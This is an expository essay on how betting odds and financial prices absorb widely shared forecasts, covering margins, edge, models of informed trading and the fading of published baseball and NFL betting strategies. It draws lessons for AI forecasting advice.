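# How betting and financial markets absorb widely shared machine forecasts, and what that predicts for AI advice

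## Betting odds, forecasts and what it means to have an edge

A betting market lets people stake money on an uncertain event, such as a football match, horse race or election, at prices that depend on how likely each outcome looks. Anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by betting against it, which pushes the price towards the true probability. After enough of these bets, the price is itself a forecast, often a very good one. Statistical models have competed with these prices for decades. The public now also has AI forecasters, large language models that give a probability for almost any future event, and people who ask the same few systems are likely to get similar answers.

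Betting provides a long record of what happens when many people get the same forecast, because ratings, statistics and whole strategies have become public and the prices and results have been kept. That record is useful for studying three questions about AI advice. Do people still gain from a good forecast once everyone else has it? Can a forecast change the event it predicts if enough people act on it? Do investors and officials who consult similar systems make the same decisions, including the same mistakes?

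### How a betting price comes about

Most people bet with a bookmaker, a firm that posts odds and takes the other side of every bet. In the decimal format common in Europe, odds of 1.91 mean that a winning one-dollar bet returns $1.91, including the dollar staked. Americans write the same odds as −110, meaning that a bettor risks $110 to win $100. The bookmaker may change its odds before the match, but customers who have already bet keep their original odds, so the firm can lose heavily on a single result.

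On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other instead of against a bookmaker. One posts an offer, another accepts it, and the exchange charges a fee for matching them. Betfair, a large exchange, deals mainly in sport. Prediction markets such as Kalshi in the United States work the same way, but they also cover politics, the economy and the weather, and they quote prices in cents. The economist Karl Whelan of University College Dublin explains in his lecture notes *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (2026) that a price of 25 cents is equivalent to decimal odds of 4. The buyer of a 25-cent contract puts up 25 cents, the other party puts up 75, and whoever is right collects the dollar.

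Racetracks have traditionally run pools. The operator collects all the stakes, deducts its share and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. In an example from Whelan's *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (2026), bettors stake $1,000 and the operator keeps 10%, which leaves $900. Each dollar on the winning horse then returns $2 if bettors staked $450 on it, or $1.50 if they staked $600. The odds are not final until betting closes, so a bettor cannot lock in good odds. A large bet also worsens its own odds.

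### Implied probabilities and the margin

Fair decimal odds are the inverse of the true chance, so an event with a one-in-three chance has fair odds of 3. Bookmakers offer slightly lower odds. Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, writes their pricing rule as D = (1 − m)/p, where D is the decimal odds, p is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance and m is the margin, the share of each stake the bookmaker expects to keep.

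Suppose both sides of a bet have odds of 1.91. Each has an implied probability of 1/1.91, or 52.4%, and the two sum to 104.7%. Real probabilities would sum to 100%, and the excess comes from the margin. The margin is 1 − 1/1.047, or 4.5%, which is slightly smaller than the excess. Dividing each implied probability by the total removes the excess and gives 50% a side, but a customer must still win more than 52.4% of such bets to make money.

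The same steps work for three outcomes. Before Aston Villa beat Tottenham in January 2026, a bookmaker offered 2.625 on Tottenham, 3.4 on the draw and 2.5 on Villa. The inverses sum to 107.5%, so the margin was about 7%, and the corrected probabilities were 35.4%, 27.4% and 37.2%.

Margins differ a good deal between venues. For England's match against Serbia in November 2025, Whelan found margins of 4.7% to 8.5% at bookmakers and about 1.6% on Betfair's best prices after commission. Kalshi's fee is 7% of the price times one minus the price, which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, so a buyer can expect a profit only if the true probability is above 51.75%. A forecast may therefore be accurate enough to make money on an exchange but not at a bookmaker.

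### The edge

The edge is the expected profit per unit staked. A bet that returns D per unit staked with true probability p, and nothing otherwise, has an edge of pD − 1.

At odds of 1.91, a bet with a 55% true chance of winning has an edge of 0.55 × 1.91 − 1, or about 0.05, which is five cents of expected profit on each dollar staked. If the true chance is 52%, the same bet loses an average of 0.7 cents on the dollar, even though it wins more often than it loses. This three-point difference determines whether the bet is profitable, but nobody can observe the true chance directly. Luck also makes an edge hard to detect from results. A bettor with a true win rate of 55% needs about 1,500 bets before their record is likely to be two standard errors above the break-even rate.

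The formula includes price as well as probability, so accuracy alone doesn't give a bettor an edge. Someone who backs strong favourites at odds of 1.25 and wins 78% of the time loses 2.5 cents per dollar bet, while someone who backs outsiders at odds of 6 and wins only 20% of the time makes 20 cents. *Wages of wins* (Zimmermann, 2017) tested models of American basketball and football as betting tools and found that high accuracy did not automatically bring a high payout, because so much depended on which games a model got right.

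*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) fits a standard goal-scoring model, which rates each club's attack and defence, to matches in Serie A, Italy's top football division. Over 2,660 matches between 2019 and 2026, the model's most likely result came true 53.4% of the time. A forecast based only on the past frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins was right 40.6% of the time, so the model had some skill. But the closing odds, the last odds before kick-off, were right 54.8% of the time. Pitcan then tried blending the model with the closing odds in every proportion, and the best blend gave the model zero weight. A variant built on shots on target improved the goals model when blended with it at a weight of 0.35, but it also added nothing to the odds. The model did not use news of injuries or line-ups, which the closing odds reflect, so a forecaster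 with private information of that kind might do better.

Public ratings do no better in a much larger sample of European football matches. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) reports that Elo ratings, a method from chess that raises or lowers a team's score after each result, explain 9.1% of the variation in results. Bookmakers' odds explain 12.1%, and adding the ratings to the odds raises that figure by 0.03 percentage points.

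Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For an event with three possible results, researchers usually add up the three squared gaps, which puts the scores on a different scale. On Pitcan's matches, guessing one third for each result scored 0.667, the model scored 0.586 and the closing odds scored 0.572. The Brier score rewards honest and well-informed probabilities but does not depend on prices, so a forecaster with an excellent score has no edge if the odds already imply the same probabilities.

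A bettor can profit even with a less accurate forecast than the bookmaker's. The bookmaker has to quote a price on every match, while the bettor can choose which matches to bet on. A model with larger errors overall may therefore still find bets on which the bookmaker is wrong, provided the two do not make the same errors. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) develops this idea, but its tests found no systematic bias in the odds and the bookmaker was precise on average, so there may be little for a bettor to find.

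### Efficient prices

Economists call a financial market efficient when its prices incorporate all relevant available information, so investors cannot easily use that information to beat the market. Betting needs a modified definition because the average bettor loses. Richard Thaler and William Ziemba proposed two in 1988. Under the weak version, no bet has a positive expected profit. Under the strong version, every bet on an event has the same expected return, so studying the runners does not improve a bettor's expected return.

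Most betting markets come close to meeting the weak standard but miss the strong one. Bettors tend to lose more per dollar on outsiders than on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. As a result, the simple correction for the margin overstates outsiders' chances. Older explanations assume that bettors enjoy risk or misjudge small probabilities. *Market structure and prices in online betting markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026) offers an explanation that requires neither assumption. When people disagree about the chances, demand for outsiders responds less to the odds, so a bookmaker facing weak competition can charge more for them.

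Closing odds are the usual benchmark because they have had the longest time to reflect news. Whelan found that odds in the English Premier League and American professional basketball predict results better as the game approaches, although they contain most of the useful information a day or two earlier. In the StatsByLopez post *Lessons hidden in sports betting markets*, the statistician Michael Lopez calls closing odds the most accurate single piece of public information about a professional game. He advises amateurs not to bet.

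### How bookmakers choose their odds

According to a popular account, bookmakers move the odds until equal money sits on both sides, then collect their commission from the losers, whichever side wins. Levitt's *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), a working paper that became *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004), tested this using the number of bets on each side, which researchers rarely see. The data came from a contest at an online bookmaker, in which 285 people made 19,770 picks on the 2001–02 National Football League season. They bet against the spread, a handicap on the favourite that makes each game roughly an even bet.

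In almost half the games, at least two-thirds of the bets were on one side. Bettors preferred favourites, especially those playing away, which drew 68% of the bets in their games. Levitt concluded that bookmakers predict results better than their customers do, know which teams customers prefer, and profit from that preference. They set the handicap a little too high, so favourites beat it in only 48.2% of 4,793 games over 21 seasons. By Levitt's figures, bettors as a group should therefore win 49.45% of their bets instead of 50%, which raises the bookmaker's gross profit by 23%.

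Bookmakers can move the handicap only so far before anyone who always backs the underdog wins more than the 52.4% of bets needed to break even. They had gone about that far, and slightly too far for away favourites, where betting against every one would have made a small profit. Levitt found little sign of individual skill at exploiting such gaps, as contestants who had done well so far did no better in the following weeks.

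The contest is an imperfect stand-in for real betting, because entrants competed for a prize fund and every pick counted the same. Later evidence confirms that books are unbalanced. Whelan (2026), in *The Book Balancing Myth*, shows that the weekly profit rates of New York's three largest sportsbooks swing widely and occasionally turn negative, whereas a firm with balanced books would earn a steady rate. It is less settled whether bookmakers also distort their prices. Whelan cites a German bookmaker that took about 80% of the money on one side of its bets on the number of goals. It did not adjust the odds, and average returns were equal on both sides.

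*The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) shows why customers' lean towards one side and the distortion in the price both matter. Besides its ordinary commission, a bookmaker gains from the product of the two, so a lean without a distortion earns nothing extra. (It also gains if customers' money tends to land on the eventual loser for any other reason.) In 1,139 baseball games from the summer of 2026, the favourites' share of the money exceeded their implied probability by 24 to 30 percentage points, but Dmochowski detected no matching distortion. The bookmaker's profit was 5.20% of stakes, against the 4.39% that a balanced book would have earned. This is weak evidence against Levitt, because the uncertainty around the profit figure runs from 0.88% to 9.35%, easily wide enough to allow for the extra profit he estimated, about one cent per dollar staked.

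### Why economists study betting

Betting prices are easier to check than share prices because every bet has a final value and a date when it is settled. A share never expires, and its price today depends partly on what somebody will pay for it tomorrow, so an economist who suspects that the price is wrong may wait years without finding out. Thaler and Ziemba made this the main argument for studying racetracks in their 1988 column *Anomalies*.

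*Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* (Moskowitz, 2021) adds a reason based on risk. A stock-picking strategy may earn high returns because it finds mispriced stocks, or because investors are fairly compensated for the risk of heavy losses in a recession, and the returns alone don't show which. Football results don't depend on recessions, so if a betting strategy keeps winning for longer than luck can explain, the odds were wrong.

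Moskowitz tested whether bettors overreact. Between the opening and close of betting, prices moved towards teams with good recent form, but those teams then did worse on average than the closing odds implied. So even closing odds contain small, predictable errors, but the cost of betting was larger than the profit from exploiting them.

The method works because betting on a team does not affect whether it wins, match-fixing aside. A falling share price, by contrast, can damage a company by making it harder to raise money.

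## Why profits shrink when many people trade on the same forecast

Pitcan's goals model had no edge because the closing odds already reflected its information. People who bet on a public model's forecasts move that information into the odds, and each bet makes the odds a little worse for the next person making the same bet. This is easiest to see in racing pools, because no bookmaker sets the odds.

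### One bettor with a good forecast

Suppose bettors have put $100,000 into a pool, the track keeps 17.5%, and $18,000 of the money is on one horse. If the horse wins, its backers share $82,500, or about $4.58 per dollar staked. One bettor has a model that correctly estimates the horse's chance of winning at 25%. Before she bets, the expected profit is 0.25 × 4.583 − 1, or about 14.6 cents per dollar.

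Her own stake will worsen those odds, however. If she stakes x dollars, the whole pool grows to 100,000 + x while the money on her horse grows to 18,000 + x, which is a much larger change in proportion. Her expected profit is

x × [0.25 × 0.825 × (100,000 + x)/(18,000 + x) − 1].

A stake of $1,000 earns $96 on average, and a stake of $2,500 earns only $78. The best stake is about $1,580, with an expected gain of about $110. At that stake, the edge has halved to seven cents per dollar. Another dollar would still earn seven cents, but it would reduce the return on the money she has already staked by about the same amount, so she stops.

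About $3,300 of informed money in total removes the edge. The horse then pays $4.00 per dollar, which is break-even for a 25% chance. Only 20.6% of the pool's money is on it, because the track's deduction means any further bet would lose money on average. The market therefore stops absorbing the forecast once betting on it is no longer profitable, which can be well before the odds are accurate. Terrell and Farmer (1996), in *Optimal Betting and Efficiency in Parimutuel Betting Markets with Information Costs*, modelled a pool whose bettors can buy the true probabilities. They traced both the inaccuracy of racing odds and the favourite-longshot bias to the track's deduction.

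### Many bettors with the same forecast

If ten bettors have the same correct forecast and each allows for the bets of the other nine, they stake about $300 each and expect to gain $3.46 each. With a hundred bettors, the expected gain is four cents each.

The ten together gain about $35, less than a third of the $110 one bettor would have made alone. Larger stakes worsen the odds, and while a lone bettor bears all of the resulting loss, each of the ten bears only a tenth of it, so they bet more than would maximize their combined profit. They could agree to stake $158 each and share the $110, but then any one of them would gain by staking more.

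Even this assumes that the bettors know how many rivals they have, which they often don't in a real pool. *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) starts from the fact that informed bettors commit their money without seeing what other informed bettors are staking at the same moment. Suppose everyone with the forecast thinks she is the only one who has it, and so stakes $1,580. On average, two such bettors gain about $8 each, three lose about $80 each, and ten lose about $465 each, although the forecast is exactly right.

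### The same competition in a financial market

In a betting pool the payout rule changes the odds automatically, but in a stock market somebody has to decide how far to move the price. Much of the theory of how they do this builds on Kyle (1985). The model has an informed trader, who knows what a share will turn out to be worth, and uninformed traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. Market makers fill everyone's orders. They see the total but can't tell who placed which order, so they raise the price when net demand is high and lower it when net demand is low, by just enough to break even on average.

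Suppose N traders correctly forecast that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and market makers raise the price by a fixed amount for each extra share demanded. Like the bettor in the pool, each trader can profit on more shares by buying more, but this raises the price of all of them. When all N traders choose their most profitable orders at once, each buys enough to close 1/(N + 1) of the gap between price and value, so together they close N/(N + 1) of it. On average, one trader moves the price to $105, ten move it to $109.09, and a hundred move it to $109.90.

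The profit per share is whatever gap remains, so it drops from $5 with one trader to about ten cents with a hundred. Each trader's order also shrinks, in proportion to 1/√N, because all of them have to hide among the same uninformed orders. Multiplying the two gives the expected profit of each trader, which Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, write as

s/(√N(N + 1)),

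where s is the standard deviation of the asset's value times the standard deviation of uninformed trading. (The standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies around its average.) The price removes N/(N + 1) of the uncertainty about the value, measured by its variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| Traders with the forecast | Each earns | All earn together | Share of the information in the price |
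|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5s | 0.5s | 50% |
| 10 | 0.029s | 0.29s | 91% |
| 100 | 0.001s | 0.10s | 99% |

If the value typically varies by $2 a share and uninformed orders by 5,000 shares, s is $10,000. A trader who has the forecast alone then expects a profit of $5,000, while each of ten traders who share it expects $287, and each of a hundred expects $9.90. These profits come entirely from the uninformed traders, whose total expected losses fall from $5,000 to $990 as competition grows from one informed trader to a hundred.

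The table describes a single round of trading, but most information stays useful for longer. Kyle's lone trader spreads the orders out, so the price absorbs the information steadily and reflects all of it only at the end. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that when several traders have the same information, they all trade heavily at the start, because anyone who waits finds that the others have already moved the price. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, the price absorbs all the information at once. *Information and Learning in Markets* (Vives, 2009) explains that risk-averse traders trade even faster, because they want to trade before later price changes can hurt them.

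A group of traders would usually earn more by agreeing to hold back, as the ten bettors would. *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) finds an exception. It keeps Kyle's set-up but makes the informed traders unsure how much the uninformed orders vary. When that uncertainty is large enough, one competing trader can expect to earn more than a whole colluding group. This does not restore the profits of a trader who is the only one with the forecast.

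### How a cheaper forecast brings in more users

So far the number of traders has been fixed. In practice, people decide whether a forecast is worth getting based on its price and the time it takes to use.

If the forecast costs $500 in the market where s is $10,000, six traders will buy it. Each earns $583 before paying for it, but a seventh buyer would cut that to $472 and all seven would lose money. If the cost falls to $5, the number of users rises to 158 and each earns almost exactly $5. Profit per trader after paying for the forecast therefore falls from $83 to less than a cent, while the share of the information contained in the price rises from 86% to more than 99%. When there are many users, their number is roughly (s/c)^(2/3), where c is the cost, so cutting the cost to a thousandth attracts about a hundred times as many users.

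AI makes good probability estimates cheaper. They used to require a specialist or a well-built statistical model. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) judged that leading language models were gradually reaching the level of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. A subscription to such a model costs little, and each additional question costs almost nothing.

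Most people who ask an AI system about the future will never trade on the answer, so the number of users is a poor guide to N. But the table shows that ten traders with enough money put 91% of a forecast into the price. An ordinary investor who consults the same model will therefore probably find that professionals with the same information have already moved the price. It makes little difference to that investor whether the forecast has a thousand other users or a million.

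A firm that owns a good forecast can trade on it privately or sell it. *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information* (Cespa, 2006) compares the two. An analyst who sells the same information over time competes with her own past sales, as a maker of durable goods does. She loses some control over how fast the information spreads, and the market becomes deeper and its prices more informative than when an insider trades on the information directly. By this reasoning, a company that sells access to its AI forecasts makes prices more accurate than one that keeps them for its own trading desk, which leaves its customers less to gain from trading on the forecasts.

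### Why prices cannot contain everything

If competition continues until the profit is gone, it is not obvious why anyone would pay for the forecast. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) turned this puzzle into a proof. Suppose information is costly and the price reveals all of it. Traders can then do just as well by reading the price, so nobody pays for information. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information and buying some becomes worthwhile, so neither situation can last.

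They resolve this with a price that reveals most, but not all, of the information. In the model, some traders pay to learn part of an asset's future return and the rest see only its price. The asset's supply also varies at random, so an uninformed trader who sees a high price can't tell whether others have good news or the asset is scarce. As more people pay for the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of paying shrinks, until informed and uninformed traders are equally well off after costs.

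Where only some of the traders end up informed, the model gives an exact formula for how much the price reveals:

share revealed = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If the two variances are equal and ac is 0.05, the price reflects 89.5% of what the informed traders have learned. If the information becomes ten times cheaper, the price reflects 99%.

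The random variation in supply does not appear in the formula. More variation hides informed trading better and makes information more profitable, but this draws in more informed traders until the price is exactly as informative as before. Similarly, when fans rush to back their favourite team, experts can win more, so more of them bet, and in the model the odds end up as informative as they were.

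A free forecast avoids the paradox, since nobody has to recover its cost. But it relies on work that someone has to pay for, such as reporting injuries or collecting economic statistics. If prices absorb free forecasts almost at once, only people who find out something not already in the forecasts can still profit from trading.

Grossman and Stiglitz also predicted that there would be little trading in markets where information is very cheap, because when everyone has learned the same thing, nobody wants to sell at a price that someone else would pay. The price can jump to its new level with hardly any shares changing hands, so there is little chance to buy at the old one.

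### When forecasts are similar but not the same

Two people who use the same AI system to forecast a share's value may get different answers because they asked different questions or added something they already knew. *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (Foster and Viswanathan, 1996) extended Kyle's model to traders whose signals overlap only in part. The similarity of the signals significantly affected the traders' profits and the amount of information in the price. The price contained less information when the signals were less similar.

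Suppose a share trades at $100, and one trader forecasts $108 while another forecasts $112. Both buy at first, and their combined orders push the price towards $110. Near that point, the first trader thinks the share is too expensive, while the second still thinks it is cheap. The price now reflects what the forecasts have in common, so the traders have only their disagreement left to trade on.

At this stage each trader has reason to be cautious. She can subtract her own order from the total, so she learns about her rival faster than the market makers do. If she trades aggressively, she reveals more to her rival than to the market. Vives describes the result as a waiting game, in which each tries to get the other to reveal information first, and this can greatly slow absorption. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, found that when traders' signals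 partly differ, after some point the price is less informative than it would have been with a single informed trader.

This suggests that when someone combines a widely shared AI forecast with her own knowledge, the price will absorb the forecast quickly, because everyone who has it competes to use it. Her own knowledge should stay profitable for longer and be worth more to her.

Independent errors can also protect profits. In Dridi and Germain's model, each trader sees the asset's true value plus an independent random error. If r is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the asset's value, each trader earns s√(1 + r)/(√N(N + 1 + 2r)). With a hundred traders and r equal to 1, that is 0.0014s, compared with 0.0010s when they make no errors. With four or more traders, some amount of error leaves every trader better off because they compete less aggressively.

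Dridi and Germain describe this as a case in which total profits survive even with an unlimited number of traders, but that holds only if the errors grow as traders join. With a hundred traders, profits are highest when the errors have a variance 48.5 times that of the asset, which makes the forecasts nearly worthless. With errors of any fixed size, profits still shrink towards zero as the number of traders rises, only a little more slowly.

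### The price absorbs the mistakes too

When everybody uses the same forecast, they also share its errors, and the price reflects both. If a hundred traders have equally good forecasts, with r equal to 1 and independent errors, the errors largely cancel out across their orders. By Dridi and Germain's formula, the price then removes 97% of the uncertainty about the asset's value. If the hundred traders instead share a single forecast of the same quality, its error doesn't cancel, and the price removes only 49.5% of the uncertainty. It could never remove more than half, however many people joined. Each trader also earns about half as much as with independent errors. Later research on correlated errors, where different models make the same mistake, examines how often AI systems put people in this second situation.

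Kyle's traders know how reliable their forecast is and trade less when it is poor, so the price is right on average, though imprecise. People who trust a forecast too much push the price too far. In the racing pool example, suppose the model is wrong and the horse's true chance is 18%, as the pool originally implied. The model's followers still bet $3,300 on the horse. They lose 28 cents on the dollar on average, and their bets raise the horse's share of the pool from the correct 18% to 20.6%.

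Someone who recognised the mistake still couldn't profit by backing the other horses. Those bets would lose 14.8 cents on the dollar after the track's deduction, compared with 17.5 cents before the model's followers arrived. On an exchange with low fees, a sceptic could profit by trading against the same error if she had an independent forecast and enough money to move the price.

Traders who plan to sell soon have less reason to correct a shared error. They need the price to move before they sell, and it moves if other people act on the same forecast, whether or not the forecast is right. A short-term trader may reasonably pay more attention to a popular forecast than to a better one of her own, because she is predicting what others will do. Popularity can also make a forecast more valuable to whoever gets it first, since later followers buy from her at a higher price.

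### Forecasts that keep their value when everyone has them

All the losses from sharing described so far come from rivalry. A bet or trade makes money only if the price is wrong, and others who know it is wrong will correct it by trading. Many decisions involve no rivals. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a commuter would pay $2 to avoid carrying an umbrella for a day and $10 to avoid getting soaked. Without a forecast, she should carry the umbrella every day, at a cost of $2 a day. With a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 70% on a third of days and 10% on the rest, she carries it only on the 70% days, and her average cost falls to $1.33 a day. The forecast saves her the same 67 cents a day even if a million other commuters have it.

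The same forecast could also guide a bet on the weather. If a contract that pays a dollar when it rains costs 30 cents on a day when the true chance of rain is 70%, the first buyers expect to gain 40 cents per contract before fees. Once enough people have bought, the contract costs 70 cents and the expected gain is gone. That gain is the forecast's competitive value, which disappears when the forecast is widely shared. The forecast still has personal value because it helps people make better choices of their own. This benefit may even spread, since people who never saw the forecast can use the contract's price to decide whether to take an umbrella.

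Forecasts can also lose value outside betting markets as more people act on them. A forecast that air fares will rise next week helps a traveller only while cheap seats are left, and a prediction that a neighbourhood will become fashionable is worth less to a house buyer once every other buyer has read it.

Much advice has some value that doesn't depend on how many people follow it and some that does. Suppose an AI system gives a sound warning of a recession. A worker who builds up her savings will be financially safer however many others do the same. To gain by selling her shares, she needs a buyer who hasn't taken the warning into account, and if everyone has heard it, the price will already have fallen.

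## What happened to American betting odds when strategies and statistics became public

To test whether a profitable forecast stops making money once it is public, economists need to know when it became public and have prices from before and after that date. American sports betting offers both. For decades economists have published betting strategies with the exact rule and the seasons in which it made money, so anyone can apply the same rule to later games. Baseball also changed more broadly around 2000, when detailed statistics became free on the internet.

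### Betting on baseball underdogs in April

Baseball bettors usually bet on which team will win, at different odds for each team, instead of against a spread. Earlier research found little to exploit in these odds. Woodland and Woodland (1997), in *Efficiency in gambling markets involving spread*, found the reverse of the usual favourite-longshot bias, with underdogs returning slightly more than favourites, but the difference was too small to cover the bookmaker's margin.

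Ryan, Gramm and McKinney (2012), in *Information effects in major league baseball betting markets*, then looked at the date of each bet. The odds still seemed efficient over the whole season, but betting on underdogs in April would have made a profit overall from 2001 to 2010. They attributed this to a lack of information, because teams have played only a few games in April and bettors and bookmakers have to rely on last year's results. The main difficulty was probably working out which team was better, though judging the size of the gap also mattered.

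A small misjudgement by a bookmaker can give bettors an edge. Suppose a bookmaker gives an underdog a 40% chance and offers odds of 2.4, which include a 4% margin. If last year's results exaggerate the gap between the teams and the underdog's true chance is 43%, a bet on the underdog has an expected profit of 0.43 × 2.4 − 1, or about three cents per dollar staked.

Ryan and Celestin (2018), in *Game over*, re-examined the strategy after its publication. They used the original definition of early games, those in the first half of April, and added a second, those in the first two weeks of the season, because opening day changes from year to year. The overall market was as efficient as before, and the early-season profits had disappeared. They attributed up to half of the drop in returns to bettors' behaviour, with the share varying by strategy.

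That leaves at least half of the drop unexplained. Bookmakers may have read the same research, or noticed their own April losses, and offered worse odds on underdogs from the start. April underdogs may have won less often in the later seasons. The original profit may have been partly luck, in which case it would have shrunk even if nobody had read the paper.

Luck is hard to rule out. A season has 2,430 games over about 26 weeks, so a two-week window contains roughly 190 games, and ten seasons give about 1,900 bets. At odds near 2.4, chance typically moves the average return on that many bets by 2.7 cents per dollar in either direction, almost as much as the edge in the example. The few seasons after publication give an even less precise estimate.

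Researchers also tend to publish the strategies that worked. If they test 20 worthless strategies, each of which wins half its bets in the long run, on 250 games apiece, the best one will on average win nearly 56% of its bets. That is more than the 52.4% a bettor needs to break even at standard odds. Over the next 250 games, its win rate will probably fall back to about 50%, so comparing the two periods would show a profit that disappeared after publication.

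Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022), in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets*, examined how often this might have happened. They collected 628 tests of simple strategies from 46 papers, all on bets against the spread, mainly in American football and basketball. More than half of the strategies were profitable in the seasons studied, counting those where betting the opposite way would have made money. By the usual statistical standard, 7% made a profit that was unlikely to be luck. But that standard is meant for a single test, and it lets through many flukes when applied to hundreds of strategies. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore required a result at least three standard errors (the typical size of a chance deviation) beyond the break-even rate. None of the 628 met this requirement. The strategies tested on the most games were also the least profitable, as you would expect if the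 profits were due to chance.

Some of the biases were probably real, however. About 3% of the strategies had win rates more than three standard errors from 50%, compared with the 0.3% expected by chance if all of them were worthless. Some of the excess may come from journals' preference for striking results and from papers that reuse the same games. The rest suggests that the odds contained small, lasting errors that were unprofitable to exploit after the bookmaker's commission.

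The review did not cover bets on baseball winners. The April result may have been more than a fluke, because underdogs had already returned slightly more than favourites in older data, and Ryan, Gramm and McKinney (2012) found similar early-season distortions in professional ice hockey odds. The explanation based on scarce information is plausible, but that is weaker support than it seems. As Vandenbruaene and colleagues point out, people can easily find a sensible reason for almost any strategy, including two that recommend opposite bets. Most likely, April underdogs were somewhat underpriced, luck made them look like better bets than they were, and bettors and bookmakers together removed most of the real underpricing.

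### Forty-two seasons of baseball odds

A single strategy shows only part of how a market learns. *Information and Market Efficiency* (Bouchard, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Harvard, uses the closing odds and results of 88,306 baseball games from 1977 to 2018. It sorts the games into 29 groups with similar odds and, for each group and period, compares the favourites' average implied probability with the share of games they won.

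The average size of the error fell slightly over the 42 seasons, but too little to distinguish the trend reliably from chance. In earlier decades the odds were close to the results in some years and far from them in others, but these swings became smaller over time, which Bouchard calls a gain in precision. Using five-year periods, the typical swing fell by about 0.9 percentage points after 1997–2001 and by about 0.8 points after 2002–2006. Only these two drops appeared whether Bouchard grouped the seasons in twos, threes, fours or fives.

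The timing fits the spread of public statistics. Free databases such as Baseball Reference appeared around then, and baseball clubs took up statistical analysis more widely after 2002. But the timing does not prove that public statistics were the cause, and Bouchard does not claim that it does. The internet also brought online bookmakers, which made it easier to compare odds and bet at the best ones. Bouchard's odds come from one source up to 2000 and another from 2001, so the source changes in the middle of the important period. The two sources gave almost identical odds for the two seasons in which they overlap, so the switch is unlikely to have produced the result.

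Bouchard also tested whether the odds now improve faster during a season than they used to. The error in late-season weeks was about five percentage points smaller than in the opening week, which supports the idea that April odds suffer from a lack of information. If free statistics helped people recognise good teams sooner, the error should have fallen more quickly within recent seasons. Bouchard found no significant change in the speed of improvement over the full 42 years, but there is a significant increase if the comparison starts in 1982 instead of 1977, so the answer depends somewhat on the choice of years.

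One possible reason for this mixed result is that databases mostly hold past performance. They can improve everyone's estimate of a player before the season begins, but evidence about this year's team still arrives only as games are played, no matter how many people follow them.

The thesis contains another hint that information improves odds only when people bet money on it. Baseball odds became less accurate each autumn when the professional football season began, with an error about three percentage points larger than just before. Bettors place fewer baseball bets once football starts, but Bouchard could not show that this caused the drop in accuracy, and only about 250 baseball games a year take place after that date.

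Bouchard had both opening and closing odds for 11,863 games from 2013 to 2018. The odds moved against the favourite in 7,289 of them and towards the favourite in 4,242. On average, the favourite's implied probability fell by 1.2 percentage points before the game, and closing odds were more accurate than opening odds. This is consistent with Ryan and Celestin's finding that bettors' behaviour explains part of the lost profit on underdogs, since money was pushing underdogs' odds down in the years after the strategy appeared. The evidence is only suggestive, because the figures cover whole seasons and there are none from before publication. Some errors also remained. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* found that the odds for 3,681 baseball games were mostly reliable, but that some simple strategies would have made a profit.

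### Who moved the football odds?

Bookmakers set their own odds, so a mispriced bet may disappear even if customers have learned nothing. The best evidence on whether customers learned comes from American football, where researchers have records of which side customers backed.

For years, home underdogs, teams playing at home that the spread treats as the weaker side, beat the spread more often than they should have. Amoako-Adu, Marmer and Yagil described the pattern in 1985, and many others tested it. In the results that Vandenbruaene and colleagues collected, home underdogs in the National Football League beat the spread 55.6% of the time in 1973–1987, 53.2% in 1981–2000, 51.2% in 2002–2009 and 49.0% in 2009–2017. A bettor needs 52.4% to break even, so betting on them went from a good profit to a loss. The change happened over decades and cannot be tied to a single publication date. Bouchard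 describes a similar gradual fading of published stock-market patterns, such as the tendency of shares to rise in January.

Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach used records of actual bets to examine the newer seasons in *Bettor Biases and the 'Home-Underdog' Bias in the NFL*. Customers still clearly and predictably preferred the best teams, and the stakes on the two sides did not balance. Between 2005 and 2011 they continued to favour strong visiting teams, but betting against those teams was no longer profitable. The customers' habits had not changed, so the profit must have disappeared because bookmakers stopped setting the spread to exploit them.

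The clearest case involves totals, where customers bet on whether the two teams' combined score will be over or under a number the bookmaker posts. Most people like to bet on the over. In 2002 Rodney Paul and Andrew Weinbach showed that bookmakers set the highest totals too high, and that from 1979 to 2000 bets on the under won 58.7% of the time when the total was 47.5 or more.

Kelly and Chen, in *Bettor biases and market efficiency in the NFL totals market*, applied the same rule to the following 18 seasons. From 2001 to 2009 the rule won 141 bets and lost 95 (59.7%), and it made money in eight of the nine seasons. In the next nine seasons it won 218 and lost 245 (47.1%). Luck is a weaker explanation here than for the April underdogs, because Paul and Weinbach had fixed the rule before most of these games were played, and the fall of nearly 13 percentage points is about three times its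 standard error.

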